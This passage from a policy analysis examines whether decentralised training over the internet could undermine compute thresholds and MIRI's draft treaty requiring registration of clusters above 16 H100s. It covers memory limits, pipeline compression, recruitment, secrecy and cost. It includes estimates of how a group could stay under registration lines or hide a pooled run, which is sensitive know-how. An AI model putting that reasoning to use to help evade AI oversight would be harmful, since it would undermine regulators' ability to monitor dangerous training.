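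Evidence from a completed run is more favourable to the critics. The company Prime Intellect used DiLoCo and eight-bit updates to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on computers in different places. The nodes worked alone for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent seven minutes exchanging updates. Based on the developers' reported test results, Epoch AI judges that the model performs about as well as a conventionally trained one from the same period that used a similar amount of compute. The third premise therefore seems to hold for a modest number of well-equipped nodes, but whether it holds for thousands is still a guess.

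### What fits on one GPU

Every method so far requires each node to hold a complete copy of the model, and training a model takes much more memory than running it. The usual optimiser, Adam, keeps two running averages for every parameter. At four bytes per number, the parameter and its two averages take 12 bytes, as in the memory estimate by Douillard and colleagues for Streaming DiLoCo. The gradient adds two to four bytes, depending on its precision, which brings the total to 14 to 16 bytes per parameter.

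An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so it can train a model with about 5 billion parameters. A gaming card with 16 GB can train one with about a billion. The table uses 16 bytes per parameter and leaves no room for the intermediate results of the calculation, so the practical limits are somewhat lower.

| Hardware at one site | Memory | Largest model it can train |
|---|---|---|
| One gaming card | 16 GB | 1 billion parameters |
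| One H100 | 80 GB | 5 billion |
| 8 H100s | 640 GB | 40 billion |
| 16 H100s | 1,280 GB | 80 billion |
| 134 H100s | 10,720 GB | 670 billion |

DiLoCo needs another eight bytes per parameter for the shared model and its momentum. A node can keep most of this in ordinary computer memory and load it onto the GPU a few layers at a time. Douillard and colleagues calculate that, for a 100-billion-parameter model, the streaming version needs only about 2% more GPU memory than data parallelism. An owner can also move other data off the GPU or store it less precisely, but moving data back and forth takes time.

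Adding more owners does not raise these limits. A thousand people with one H100 each can train a 5-billion-parameter model faster than one person can, but not a larger one. To use 10^25 FLOP on such a small model, they would have to train it on 330 trillion tokens, more than twenty times as many as DeepSeek-V3 used. Much of that computation would probably be wasted.

Lowering the limit from eight chips to one therefore does more than increase the number of owners needed. An owner with eight chips in one place can train a model of a useful size, and several such owners can combine their work with DiLoCo. Owners of single chips have to split the model among themselves, which requires a different kind of communication.

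### Splitting the model between homes

In pipeline parallelism, each node holds a few of the model's layers. The first node runs the text through its layers and sends the results, called activations, to the node with the next layers, and so on until the last node makes the prediction. The nodes then send error signals back in reverse order, and each node uses them to adjust its own layers. To avoid leaving most nodes idle, the software splits the text into small batches that follow one another through the pipeline, though some nodes still wait at the beginning and end.

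Nodes can split a model between them, so none has to hold all of it. Each copy of a model with 671 billion parameters would need at least 134 owners of single H100s, or about 670 owners of 16 GB gaming cards. Splitting the model would also reduce the penalty for many replicas, which depends on the number of copies rather than the number of people. On Epoch AI's trend, the penalty would be about nine if 100,000 owners each trained a full copy, and just under four if every hundred owners shared a copy, making 1,000 copies in all.

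Pipelines send data constantly, however, and the nodes cannot save it up for an occasional exchange. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) notes that methods for compressing only gradients do not cover the activations and error signals that a pipeline sends between its stages.

By a rough calculation, an H100 helping to train a large model over a connection with a 60 Mbps upload speed would sit idle about 99% of the time. Suppose each layer of the model produces 8,192 numbers per token, at 16 bits each. A node in the middle of the pipeline sends that much forward and a similar amount backward, or about 262,000 bits per token, so the connection can upload only about 230 tokens' worth per second. An H100 that holds 5 billion parameters and runs at half its peak speed could process nearly 17,000 tokens in that time.

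Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues pointed out in *SWARM Parallelism* (2023) that the balance between computation and communication improves as models grow. Doubling the width of each layer in a language model doubles the data that passes between stages but quadruples most of the arithmetic. The chips spend longer on each token, which leaves more time to send the data. The researchers call this the "square-cube law", after the rule in geometry that an object's volume grows faster than its surface.

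SWARM is a pipeline designed for unreliable computers. Several nodes hold the same layers, forming a stage, and each batch goes to whichever node is available, with faster nodes getting more work. If a node disappears, its neighbours send their results to another node in the same stage. Nodes can also move to a stage that has too few, after downloading its current parameters. Training continues as long as every stage has at least one node.

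"SWARM Parallelism" describes training a language model with a billion parameters on low-power GPUs over connections slower than 200 Mbps. The model would have had about 13 billion parameters if it had not reused its layers. Reusing them reduces the number of parameters that the nodes must store and synchronise, so the test was easier than training an ordinary 13-billion-parameter model.

Pluralis compresses the activations themselves by forcing those in each layer to follow a limited set of patterns, so the nodes can describe them with up to 100 times fewer numbers. In the rough calculation above, this would raise the connection's capacity from 230 to 23,000 tokens per second, which is enough to keep the H100 busy. *SENTINEL* (2026), a paper on detecting faulty or dishonest nodes in pipelines, reports that the method can work across four regions at 60 Mbps. Pluralis has used the method to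 train models with about 8 billion parameters, one of them on a volunteer network.

Researchers disagree about how much this compression harms the model. *SENTINEL* calls it lossless, and *Unextractable Protocol Models* describes this kind of decentralised training as "now well established". *ResBM* (2026), from the company Macrocosmos, calls pipeline training over slow connections a major challenge. In its longer tests, every compression method made the model measurably worse. The gap for Pluralis's method seemed to keep growing as training went on, while the gap for Macrocosmos's method stayed roughly constant. Macrocosmos has an interest in this comparison, but it also reported that its own method made the model worse. If the gap for Pluralis's method does keep growing, short tests would understate the harm in the very long runs that the objection depends on.

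Long documents also strain a GPU's memory, so researchers have begun to split them across GPUs. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) divided sequences of 132,000 tokens among eight GPUs joined by 300 Mbps connections. With compression, training was almost as fast as over a data centre's 100 Gbps network, and the finished model was just as good. Without it, training was more than 20 times slower than over that network. But the model had only 800 million parameters, and the connections were five times faster than a typical home upload.

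*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) describes a more radical approach that would avoid the constant traffic altogether. Each node trains one block of the model on its own task, without error signals from the other blocks. The block learns to recover the right answer from a version with a certain amount of random noise added. The finished model runs the blocks in order, from the one trained on the most noise to the one trained on the least. On a small text dataset, its error was close to that of a conventionally trained model, at 1.36 compared with about 1.32. Each node used only a few gigabytes of GPU memory.

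In simulations of the method, a model trained with 86% of updates arriving before the deadline was as good as one trained with perfect timing, but quality fell sharply when fewer than about 60% arrived in time. Toth and Oprisa work for the company developing BlockTrain, and their tests were tiny compared with a frontier run. If the approach worked for large models, it would remove much of the memory obstacle, but so far there is little reason to expect it to work at that scale.

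*Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (September 2026) combines several of these methods. It joins Streaming DiLoCo to a pipeline with compressed activations, and compresses the updates with PowerSGD, which replaces a large table of numbers with the product of two much smaller ones. The system fine-tunes an existing language model rather than training one from scratch. Some popular fine-tuning methods save memory by training only a small set of added parameters, but the paper notes that a pipeline using them still has to send the full activations.

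For a group of single-GPU owners, the second premise is therefore true of models with several billion parameters and plausible for larger ones. Epoch AI is more confident and expects that developers can combine existing methods to train much larger models, and that bandwidth won't limit them any time soon. But it warns that many of these methods are untested at scale or in combination. Pluralis also sees no fundamental technical barrier, though its business depends on this being true.

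### Why reinforcement learning spreads more easily

After the main training run, developers often improve a model with reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at problems such as mathematics or programming exercises, a program scores the answers, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Most of the computation goes into producing the attempts, which is much easier to divide among strangers.

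A node that produces attempts only runs the model, so it needs no gradients or optimiser data. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 GB of memory and fits on one H100, while training it would take about 512 GB. The nodes do not have to communicate with each other, and each sends back only text and a little extra data. The largest transfer is the updated model, which would take nearly two and a half hours to download at 60 Mbps.

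Delays do little harm if training is asynchronous, meaning that nodes may use a slightly outdated version of the model, often two to five updates behind the current one. Nodes can keep producing attempts while a new version is being sent, so a slow connection does not leave them idle.

Prime Intellect used this approach to train INTELLECT-2 from an existing model with 32 billion parameters. More than 800 nodes contributed, according to Epoch AI. The training software compared several attempts at each problem and discarded problems on which every attempt got the same score, because they were no use for training. Each update therefore required more attempts, and the nodes that produced them used four times as much compute as the nodes that did the training.

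An owner with one H100 could therefore contribute to a much larger model than that chip could train alone. But the smaller group of training nodes still needs enough memory to update the whole model, and the project needs a capable model to start from. Prime Intellect used a centralised cluster for its next, larger run, INTELLECT-3.

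## How much computing power small actors could gather

The objection's fourth premise is that someone can bring enough owners together. Several groups have trained language models over the internet, and the largest run was about as fast as 140 H100s in one building. Far more computing power sits in homes, offices and small data centres. To use it, an organiser would have to find the owners, give them a reason to join and keep their machines running for months.

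### What internet runs have produced

INTELLECT-1, from late 2024, has 10 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, which comes to 6 × 10^22 FLOP. At its largest, the training network had 14 nodes with eight H100s each. Kryś and colleagues report that models of that generation trained over the internet scored below conventional models of the same size, though their developers mainly wanted to show that such training was possible.

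INTELLECT-2 had far more nodes but only refined an existing model, and in later tests the refined model seemed to do worse than the original. Kryś and colleagues are unsure whether the scattered hardware caused this or whether the reinforcement learning had flaws that would have appeared on any hardware.

Splitting a model across machines, as Pluralis did with models of 8 billion and 7.5 billion parameters, is one way for consumer GPUs to take part in training over the internet. Volunteers supplied the network for the 7.5-billion-parameter model. Gamers joined another training run over the internet, CrowdGPT, in December 2026.

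The largest run, described in *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), used data-centre chips. It trained a model with 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens, using 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Anyone could join without approval, but the organisers expected each participant to bring at least eight B200s, the Nvidia AI chips that followed the H100 generation. At least 70 participants contributed at some point, with about 17 in an average round.

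Someone with a gaming PC could not have joined this run, because training a model of this size at 16 bytes per parameter takes about 1,150 GB of memory at every site, as much as 15 H100s have. A B200 is more than twice as fast as an H100, so each participant exceeded the threshold of 16 H100-equivalents at which MIRI's draft agreement would require registration. The run is good evidence that a few dozen well-equipped strangers can train a model together, but weak evidence that people with one GPU each could do the same.

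Lidin and colleagues tested the model against two others trained over the internet and two trained in data centres. The table shows the scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, and HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a short description. Random guessing would score about 25% on either. The compute figures come from the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D.

| Model | Trained | Parameters | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU | HellaSwag |
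|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | over the internet | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | 33% | 70% |
| Consilience | over the internet | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24% | 64% |
| Covenant-72B | over the internet | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67% | 81% |
| K2 | in a data centre | 65 billion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 66% | 83% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | in a data centre | 70 billion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 66% | 84% |

Covenant-72B did slightly better than both data-centre models on MMLU and slightly worse on HellaSwag, with less compute than either. This is the best evidence so far that a divided run can produce a good model. However, the comparison somewhat favours Covenant-72B, because LLaMA-2-70B dates from 2023 and Covenant-72B was trained on newer web text and, near the end, on a mixture that included instructions, computer code and mathematics. Lidin and colleagues, most of whom work for the company that ran the project,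 acknowledge that they did not control for such differences. Internet runs can also produce poor models. Consilience used nearly five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 and did no better than guessing on MMLU.

### The distance to the frontier

Covenant-72B used about a twentieth as much compute as the EU's threshold and about a two-hundredth as much as California's. Epoch AI found that the largest earlier training run over the internet used about a thousandth as much compute as Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI. Covenant-72B used a similar fraction, which implies that Grok 4 used roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander also puts the largest decentralised run at about 0.1% of frontier scale.

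That ratio is probably out of date. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in leading training runs has been growing about fivefold a year. If that growth continued after Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest runs now use about ten times as much compute as Grok 4 did, and Covenant-72B used about 0.01% as much as the largest runs.

The gap in speed can be worked out from the timings that Lidin and colleagues report. Each participant processed 11.8 million tokens in 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates. With 17 participants, the network handled about 157,000 tokens per second, so its useful speed was

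6 × 72 billion × 157,000 ≈ 7 × 10^16 FLOP/s

An H100 at half its peak speed does about 5 × 10^14 operations per second, so the whole network had the computing power of about 140 H100s. At that rate, the run would take about 80 days.

Epoch AI gives a much higher speed for the Covenant network, 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which would make it about 300 times slower than a leading data centre. This figure seems about ten times too high. Epoch AI also writes that today's largest networks would have to grow about 30-fold to match a volunteer project that peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which implies a current speed of about 8 × 10^16 FLOP/s. At that speed, the Covenant network would be about 4,000 times slower than a leading data centre, which Epoch AI estimates at 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s.

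### Whether the gap is closing

Internet runs have grown very quickly from a tiny start. Their compute increased 600,000-fold from 2020 to late 2025, or about 20-fold a year by Epoch AI's calculation. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year, and the time needed to close it would be

t = ln(gap) / ln(20/5)

A thousandfold gap would take five years to close. Epoch AI gives five and a half, which would mean the middle of 2031.

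Growth may have slowed in the most recent large runs. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 and appeared about 15 months later, a growth rate of roughly fivefold a year. Frontier training compute is growing at the same rate, so at this pace internet runs would never catch up. Two runs are too few to establish a new trend, but a slowdown is plausible because it is easier to grow quickly from a few chips to a hundred than from a hundred to a hundred thousand.

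Internet training runs could reach the legal thresholds much sooner than they catch up with the frontier, because the thresholds are fixed while the frontier keeps advancing. If the compute used in the largest internet run grows 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B in March 2026, it would pass the EU's threshold in about a year and California's by the end of 2027. At fivefold a year, it would pass them in early 2028 and mid-2029. Small actors are far behind the most advanced models, but a regulator concerned about any model above a fixed level of compute may have little time left.

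Epoch AI doubts that decentralised developers will gather frontier amounts of compute this decade, mainly because they would struggle to recruit enough participants. It considers the engineering feasible. The leading companies have little reason to join because they can afford data centres, which are more efficient. That leaves smaller companies with far less money. Kryś and colleagues add that the leaders can adopt any useful improvement in training over the internet. Prime Intellect had hoped to train a model as good as OpenAI's o3 by the end of 2025, but its largest run that year was INTELLECT-3, which was centralised.

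### Larger pools that already exist

Past projects give some idea of how much computing power a network could attract. The protein-simulation project Folding@home is the largest volunteer computing effort so far. Its peak came early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when it reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s, more than the world's 500 fastest listed supercomputers together. Over 100 days, that speed gives

2.43 × 10^18 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

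This is twice the EU's threshold and similar to the compute used for GPT-4 and other leading models of 2023 and 2024.

Kryś and colleagues warn that the figure does not carry over directly to AI. Folding@home gives each computer a separate piece of work, so the computers don't have to exchange data with each other as they would in training. With Epoch AI's sixfold penalty for 10,000 nodes, a run of that size might produce a model no better than a data centre could train with about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. However, today's GPUs are much faster than those of 2020, especially at the less precise arithmetic used in AI.

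At Folding@home's peak, about 280,000 GPUs supplied 94% of its speed, or roughly 8 trillion FLOP/s each. At that speed, a 100-day run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would need 7 million GPUs. If modern gaming cards are ten times as fast in practice, the run would need 700,000, two and a half times as many as Folding@home had. These figures don't include any losses from pooling.

Bitcoin is a better guide to what people will contribute for money. The machines in its network compete to solve mathematical puzzles in return for coins. Epoch AI values the machines and their buildings at about $30 billion, which it calculated by multiplying the network's total speed by the cost per unit of speed at one large mining company, IREN. The same money would pay for an AI data centre drawing about a gigawatt, which could complete a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

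Bitcoin machines cannot train a language model, so the comparison shows only how much money a network can attract. It also supports the objection less than the total suggests, because IREN is a company with industrial sites, and a similar business that bought AI chips would be far above any ownership cap. A frontier developer could also respond by linking its own sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a possible 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, ten times the power that Bitcoin's $30 billion would support.

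The third comparison is with the AI chips already in use, which Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 at about 15.7 million H100-equivalents worldwide. The largest data centre held less than 2% of them. The total is certainly higher now, and if it doubled in a year it would reach about 31 million by December 2026. Many of these chips may be idle for long periods, but most belong to large companies.

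In a summary of Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox state that about 99% of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centres that their owners could declare to governments. The remaining 1% of the 2025 stock would be 157,000 H100-equivalents. At half their peak speed, that many chips could perform about 7 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, more than xAI used to train Grok 4. A tenth of them could pass the EU's threshold in about two weeks. These chips are therefore numerous enough to matter if an organiser could get access to them and pool them without wasting much of their computing power.

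| Pool | Useful speed (FLOP/s) | Compute in 100 days (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B's network | 7 × 10^16 | 6 × 10^23 |
| Folding@home at its peak | 2.4 × 10^18 | 2 × 10^25 |
| 1% of the AI chips in use in December 2025 | 8 × 10^19 | 7 × 10^26 |
| AI data centre worth as much as Bitcoin's network | 3 × 10^20 | 3 × 10^27 |

Epoch AI concludes from Folding@home and Bitcoin that the largest networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold. With longer runs as well, they could train models on 50 to 5,000 times more compute than in 2025. Epoch AI expects this to allow three to six more years of growth at the current rate. But at 20-fold a year, a 50-fold increase takes 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase takes 2.8. The three-to-six-year estimate fits only a fourfold annual rate, which is how fast internet training runs were gaining on the frontier. Networks growing 20-fold a year would reach these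 limits before they caught up, so Epoch AI's doubts about them catching up this decade look, if anything, too mild.

### Phones and ordinary computers

Plan A's estimate was that training a frontier model on consumer devices would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. Plan A is a scenario in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* in which the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. Alexander reports the figure without explaining how it was derived.

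Suppose the world has 7 billion phones and computers, so 5–10% is 350 to 700 million. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days needs a combined speed of 5.8 × 10^19 FLOP/s, or 80 to 170 billion useful operations per second from each of those devices. The graphics processor in a modern phone can theoretically perform a trillion or more per second, so the 5–10% estimate is plausible if pooling wastes around nine-tenths of the work. For a run ten times larger, each device would have to work at around its full theoretical speed, and 5–10% would look too low.

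Alexander argues that network delays and lack of memory make small chips far less useful in practice than their raw speed suggests. He also points out that nobody has built a competitive model with cheap consumer hardware, even though AI chips are expensive and American export controls limit how many China can buy. This is fair evidence that building one this way would cost more, but a group barred from using AI chips in the ordinary way might accept a much higher cost.

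The number of people needed is a bigger obstacle than the arithmetic. Folding@home used about 5 million processors, counting GPUs and CPUs, and Plan A's estimate requires at least 70 times as many devices. Phones also run on batteries, and their owners carry them around all day.

The estimate would change if people owned many more devices. According to Plan A, once the amount of consumer hardware doubles, governments might have to limit production or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they cannot train AI. At present growth rates, that doubling would happen in the mid-2030s, though an economic boom driven by AI could make it happen sooner.

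Gaming PCs are the most useful consumer machines for training, but they make up a small share of all devices. Kryś and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had precisely estimated how much computing power a project could gather from consumer GPUs. Until someone does, the figures from Folding@home and Plan A are only rough guides to what home users could contribute.

### Why owners would join

Some people join decentralised training projects for political reasons. Kryś and colleagues say the movement aims to build models that their contributors own together and that can rival those of the largest companies. People who dislike the power of those companies, or fear that governments will restrict open models, have a reason to contribute even if the resulting model is somewhat worse. Decentralised training might also attract people with useful private data, such as conversations or recordings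 from cars, because some methods can train a model on the data without moving it off the owner's computer.

But running a GPU for months costs money. A gaming card that draws 300 watts uses 720 kilowatt-hours in 100 days, which costs about $110 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Hundreds of thousands of people ran Folding@home on their computers during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the benefit was easy to see. An AI project would have to offer volunteers a comparable benefit or pay them.

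Covenant-72B paid its participants through Bittensor, a blockchain (a public record that many computers maintain together). Software tested whether each update in a sample reduced the model's error, and used the scores to choose whose work to include. It also checked that an update helped more on the participant's own share of the text than on other text, which made it harder to earn rewards by copying. Such checks matter in any open project because strangers paid for computing have a reason to fake it.

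Payment attracted enough participants to finish the run, but fewer than it could have used. The organisers allowed up to 20 contributors per round. On average, 24 participants were active, but only 17 passed the checks and contributed. At that rate, the model would have seen too little text by the planned end of training, so the organisers extended the schedule. Even allowing for the demanding hardware requirements, the difficulty of filling 20 paid places suggests that recruiting thousands of similar sites would be hard.

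Kryś and colleagues counted about $145 million in venture capital for the main start-ups in the field by mid-2025. That would buy 5,800 H100s at $25,000 each, which could pass the EU's threshold in about six weeks. However, an ownership cap would apply to start-ups that held so many chips.

Larger companies have considered paying gamers. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Patent Proposes Paying Gamers to Let AI Train* (2026) describes a patent for using the idle GPUs in gaming PCs, with possible rewards for their owners, and raises concerns about privacy, security and wear on the hardware. The patent doesn't show that Microsoft will build the system. Start-ups already offer to rent idle gaming PCs, but only to run models that are already trained, and Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* calls the idea's profitability unproven.

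### Recruiting in secret

An open project gives investigators a lot of information. Lidin and colleagues counted Covenant-72B's participants by reading the public blockchain. Each participant also stored its updates with Cloudflare, an American internet company, at a location that all the others could see. Nobody needed approval to join, so an investigator with suitable hardware could have joined. The blockchain identifies participants by number, not by name, but Cloudflare would have records of their accounts, and a government could order the company to close those accounts.

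A secret project could avoid the blockchain and invite only people it trusted. INTELLECT-1 and Consilience both restricted membership, though not to hide. Trust becomes harder to maintain as the group grows. If each member independently has a probability p of telling the authorities, the chance that at least one of n members does so is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose each member has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking. With 17 sites like those in Covenant-72B and one member at each, the chance of a leak is under 2%. Reaching the EU's threshold in 100 days would take about 290 such sites, even if pooling them caused no extra losses, and the chance of a leak would rise to 25%. Reaching California's threshold in the same time would take about 2,900 sites, with a 95% chance of a leak. Among 700,000 gamers, a leak is almost certain.

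A small group with many chips each is therefore much easier to hide than a large group with one chip each. Lowering the number of chips an owner may hold without registering them pushes evaders to spread their chips across more people. Investigators might still miss small groups, whose members would each have to buy or rent several hundred thousand dollars' worth of hardware.

An organiser might also recruit people without telling them what they were working on. Someone who rents out a gaming PC for "AI tasks" may neither know nor care which model the work is for. A market in idle PCs could therefore supply thousands of machines to a secret run without any of the owners knowing enough to expose it. However, the company that ran the market would have records of its customers and payments, which the authorities could check.

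## Registering clusters: where to draw the line

A government can enforce a limit on training only if it knows where the chips are, so some proposals pair the limit with a duty to register large clusters. The strictest published version is MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and supervise every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for this. Their 2026 conference version keeps both numbers.

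### What the draft treaty requires

The ban at 10^24 FLOP would apply only to new models. People could keep using older ones, including the 50 to 100 models that had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, but could give them no more than 10^23 FLOP of further training. A new run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site. Anyone could do a run below 10^22 FLOP without approval.

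Like the EU and California thresholds, these limits apply to the training run, regardless of who owns the chips. The cluster rule is meant to help officials find runs that break the limits.

Under the registration rule, each government would have 120 days to list its clusters and bring them into declared facilities, where inspectors could check what the chips were doing. Large data centres could stay where they are, but clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would generally have to move into shared, secured buildings, and their owners would keep the chips and use them remotely. Anyone with 16 H100-equivalents or fewer could leave them unregistered, as long as nobody linked them to other chips to exceed that limit or used them for banned training.

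### Why sixteen

Part of the reason for choosing 16 is that such a cluster would take too long to break the ban. Scher and colleagues assume that each H100 uses its fast 8-bit arithmetic at half its peak speed, which gives about 10^15 FLOP/s. The time to reach 10^24 FLOP is then

10^24 / (16 × 10^15) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 2 years

With the more precise 16-bit arithmetic, it would take four years. The same cluster could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week, so a small laboratory could still run modest experiments on unregistered hardware.

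Nearly all private owners would also fall below the line, since sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares such a cluster to the one at a well-funded university laboratory, and estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. By that estimate, reaching the line would take roughly 50 to 160 PCs, so a few old games consoles would fall far below it.

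The threshold is not set lower because smaller clusters are harder to detect. Scher and colleagues think that authorities could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Even a threshold of 16 may be too ambitious. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* concedes that a cluster of this size "probably isn't reliably monitorable".

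Their timetable for finding existing clusters shows how they balanced speed against difficulty.

| Cluster size (H100s) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Expected registration |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | Never |

At each size listed, authorities would find the cluster about when it could finish a banned run, or slightly earlier. The timetable works less well between those sizes. Authorities would find clusters of 16 to 100 chips only gradually over two years, but a hidden cluster of 90 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 130 days.

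Exempting a single H100 from registration makes sense if it is used alone, because its owner would need 32 years to break the ban. But the standard objection concerns many such owners working together, and the treaty's designers do not expect to locate their chips. A single H100 could also pass 10^22 FLOP in 117 days, and its owner would then need approval for the run even though the chip is exempt from registration.

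The designers suggest the threshold might have to fall from 16 chips to eight, a change the treaty's technical body could propose. In an emergency, the body's director could lower the threshold immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree. An eight-chip cluster would take four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but officials would have to find much smaller sites.

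### Whether sixteen is too low

When MIRI published the draft, one reader argued in an online discussion that the line should be higher. The largest training runs at the time used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Sixteen H100s, at half their 16-bit speed, would need nearly 2,000 years to match that. Since those runs had not caused a catastrophe, the reader saw no need for such a wide margin and suggested that an unregistered cluster should take about 50 years to match them. Allowing for algorithms that need ten times less computing, the line would then be

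(5 × 10^26 / 10) / (50 years × 5 × 10^14) ≈ 64 H100s

One of the treaty's designers replied that the disagreement was mostly about the training limit, and that the calculation should use the faster 8-bit arithmetic. That change alone would halve the reader's answer to 32. Another participant noted that a frontier model would not fit in the memory of 16 H100s anyway.

The designer was right about the source of the disagreement. A regulator who wants an unregistered cluster to need at least T seconds to reach a training limit of C FLOP can set the line at

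chips = C / (s × T)

where s is the useful speed of one chip. With the treaty's own speed and a two-year margin, a limit of 10^24 FLOP gives a line of 16 H100s. The EU's 10^25 would give 160, and California's 10^26 would give 1,600. The second and third lines would be far easier to enforce, because the sites would be bigger and there would be fewer of them.

The case for the 16-chip threshold depends on the case for the 10^24 FLOP training limit, because without so strict a limit there is not much reason to supervise a university laboratory's 20 GPUs. The reader took the existing frontier as evidence of what is safe. MIRI answers that nobody knows how much computing power would produce a superintelligent system, and compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance. It also expects any treaty to take a year or two to come into effect, during which better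 algorithms would make a 10^24 FLOP model more capable. MIRI still calls the limit a gamble.

The reader's argument also considers each cluster by itself, which is a weakness whatever the training limit is. If the line rose to 64 H100s, a group that pooled its hardware would have four times as much computing power and memory at every site. Each site would then have enough memory to train a model with about 320 billion parameters without splitting it between sites. Raising the line would therefore help pooled projects more than the reader's calculation suggests.

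### What counts as one cluster

The treaty counts AI chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". The definition does not mention who owns the chips. Seventeen people with one H100 each in the same building would have a cluster to register, while a company with ten H100s in each of two cities apparently would not, unless it linked them.

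An inspector can check whether chips are in the same place by walking in and counting them, but the number that crosses the line depends on the kind of chip. Three servers with eight H100s each are over the line together. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) puts a single server with eight of the newer B200s at about 18 H100-equivalents, which is over the line by itself. As chips improve, it will take less and less equipment to cross a line fixed in H100-equivalents, and eventually a single chip could exceed it.

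Scher and colleagues would also count hardware designed for other purposes if people could repurpose it for AI, which would presumably include gaming cards. By MIRI's comparison, a gaming café with 100 PCs might have 10 to 33 H100-equivalents in one room, so some cafés could have to register their PCs as an AI cluster. The draft leaves the exact list of chips to a later annex, which could exempt gaming cards.

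**Fast connections.** MIRI set the limit at 25 Gbps because that is slower than the links between AI servers but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre. This keeps ordinary users from breaking the rule by accident, but it also lets through most of the training methods that the objection relies on. DiLoCo can train even a 671-billion-parameter model at about 1.7 Gbps per site, a fifteenth of the limit. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* accepts that such methods threaten the "core assumption behind interconnect bandwidth limits".

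Rahman estimated that the hardware for a 10^25 FLOP run at unregistered sites would cost about $13 million with 1 Gbps connections, $31 million at 100 megabits per second (Mbps), $119 million at 30 Mbps and $2.8 billion at 10 Mbps. To be a serious obstacle, a bandwidth rule would therefore have to limit connections to well below 57 Mbps, the average upload speed of an American home. Rahman considers that politically unacceptable, and it would be very hard to apply to millions of broadband customers.

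**Joint work.** The last test has no minimum speed or distance. It covers a thousand owners with one GPU each if they train a model together and their combined capacity exceeds 16 H100-equivalents.

But an inspector who finds ten H100s in an office has found a lawful number of chips. To show a violation, the authority needs evidence that those chips work with others elsewhere, and the owner can deny it. An inspector can apply the first test by looking at what is in the room, but the third requires knowing what the chips are doing and which other chips they are working with. The definition therefore forbids pooling but does little to help inspectors detect it.

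The test would be very effective for a project that operates in the open. Covenant-72B used about half the computing that the treaty allows. Its participants trained the model together, so their computers would count as one cluster and would have to move into declared facilities. American and Chinese inspectors would also have to approve the run in person at the training site, but the project had about 17 sites at a time and let anyone join. It could not have met these conditions without becoming an ordinary data-centre project.

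### What it would cost to stay under the line

Rahman's simulated developer keeps every site at or below 16 H100-equivalents, with an ordinary 100 Mbps connection at each one, and can take up to 740 days to finish the run. The table gives the cheapest result at each of three levels.

| Training compute | Sites | Hardware cost | Worth in ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (treaty ban) | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
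| 10^25 FLOP (EU) | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP (California) | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

The costs cover chips, servers and networking equipment. Buildings, electricity, staff and secrecy would be extra.

The treaty's own ban is by far the easiest to break. Scher and colleagues calculate that a single unregistered cluster could reach 10^24 FLOP in 731 days, so an owner willing to wait that long would hardly need a partner. Eight such clusters, pooled without losses, would take about three months. The 16-chip threshold therefore leaves almost no margin if even a handful of laboratories cooperate.

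At the other end of the table, the developer gets much less for its money. Rahman calculates the value of a run as

C_quality = C × η × χ

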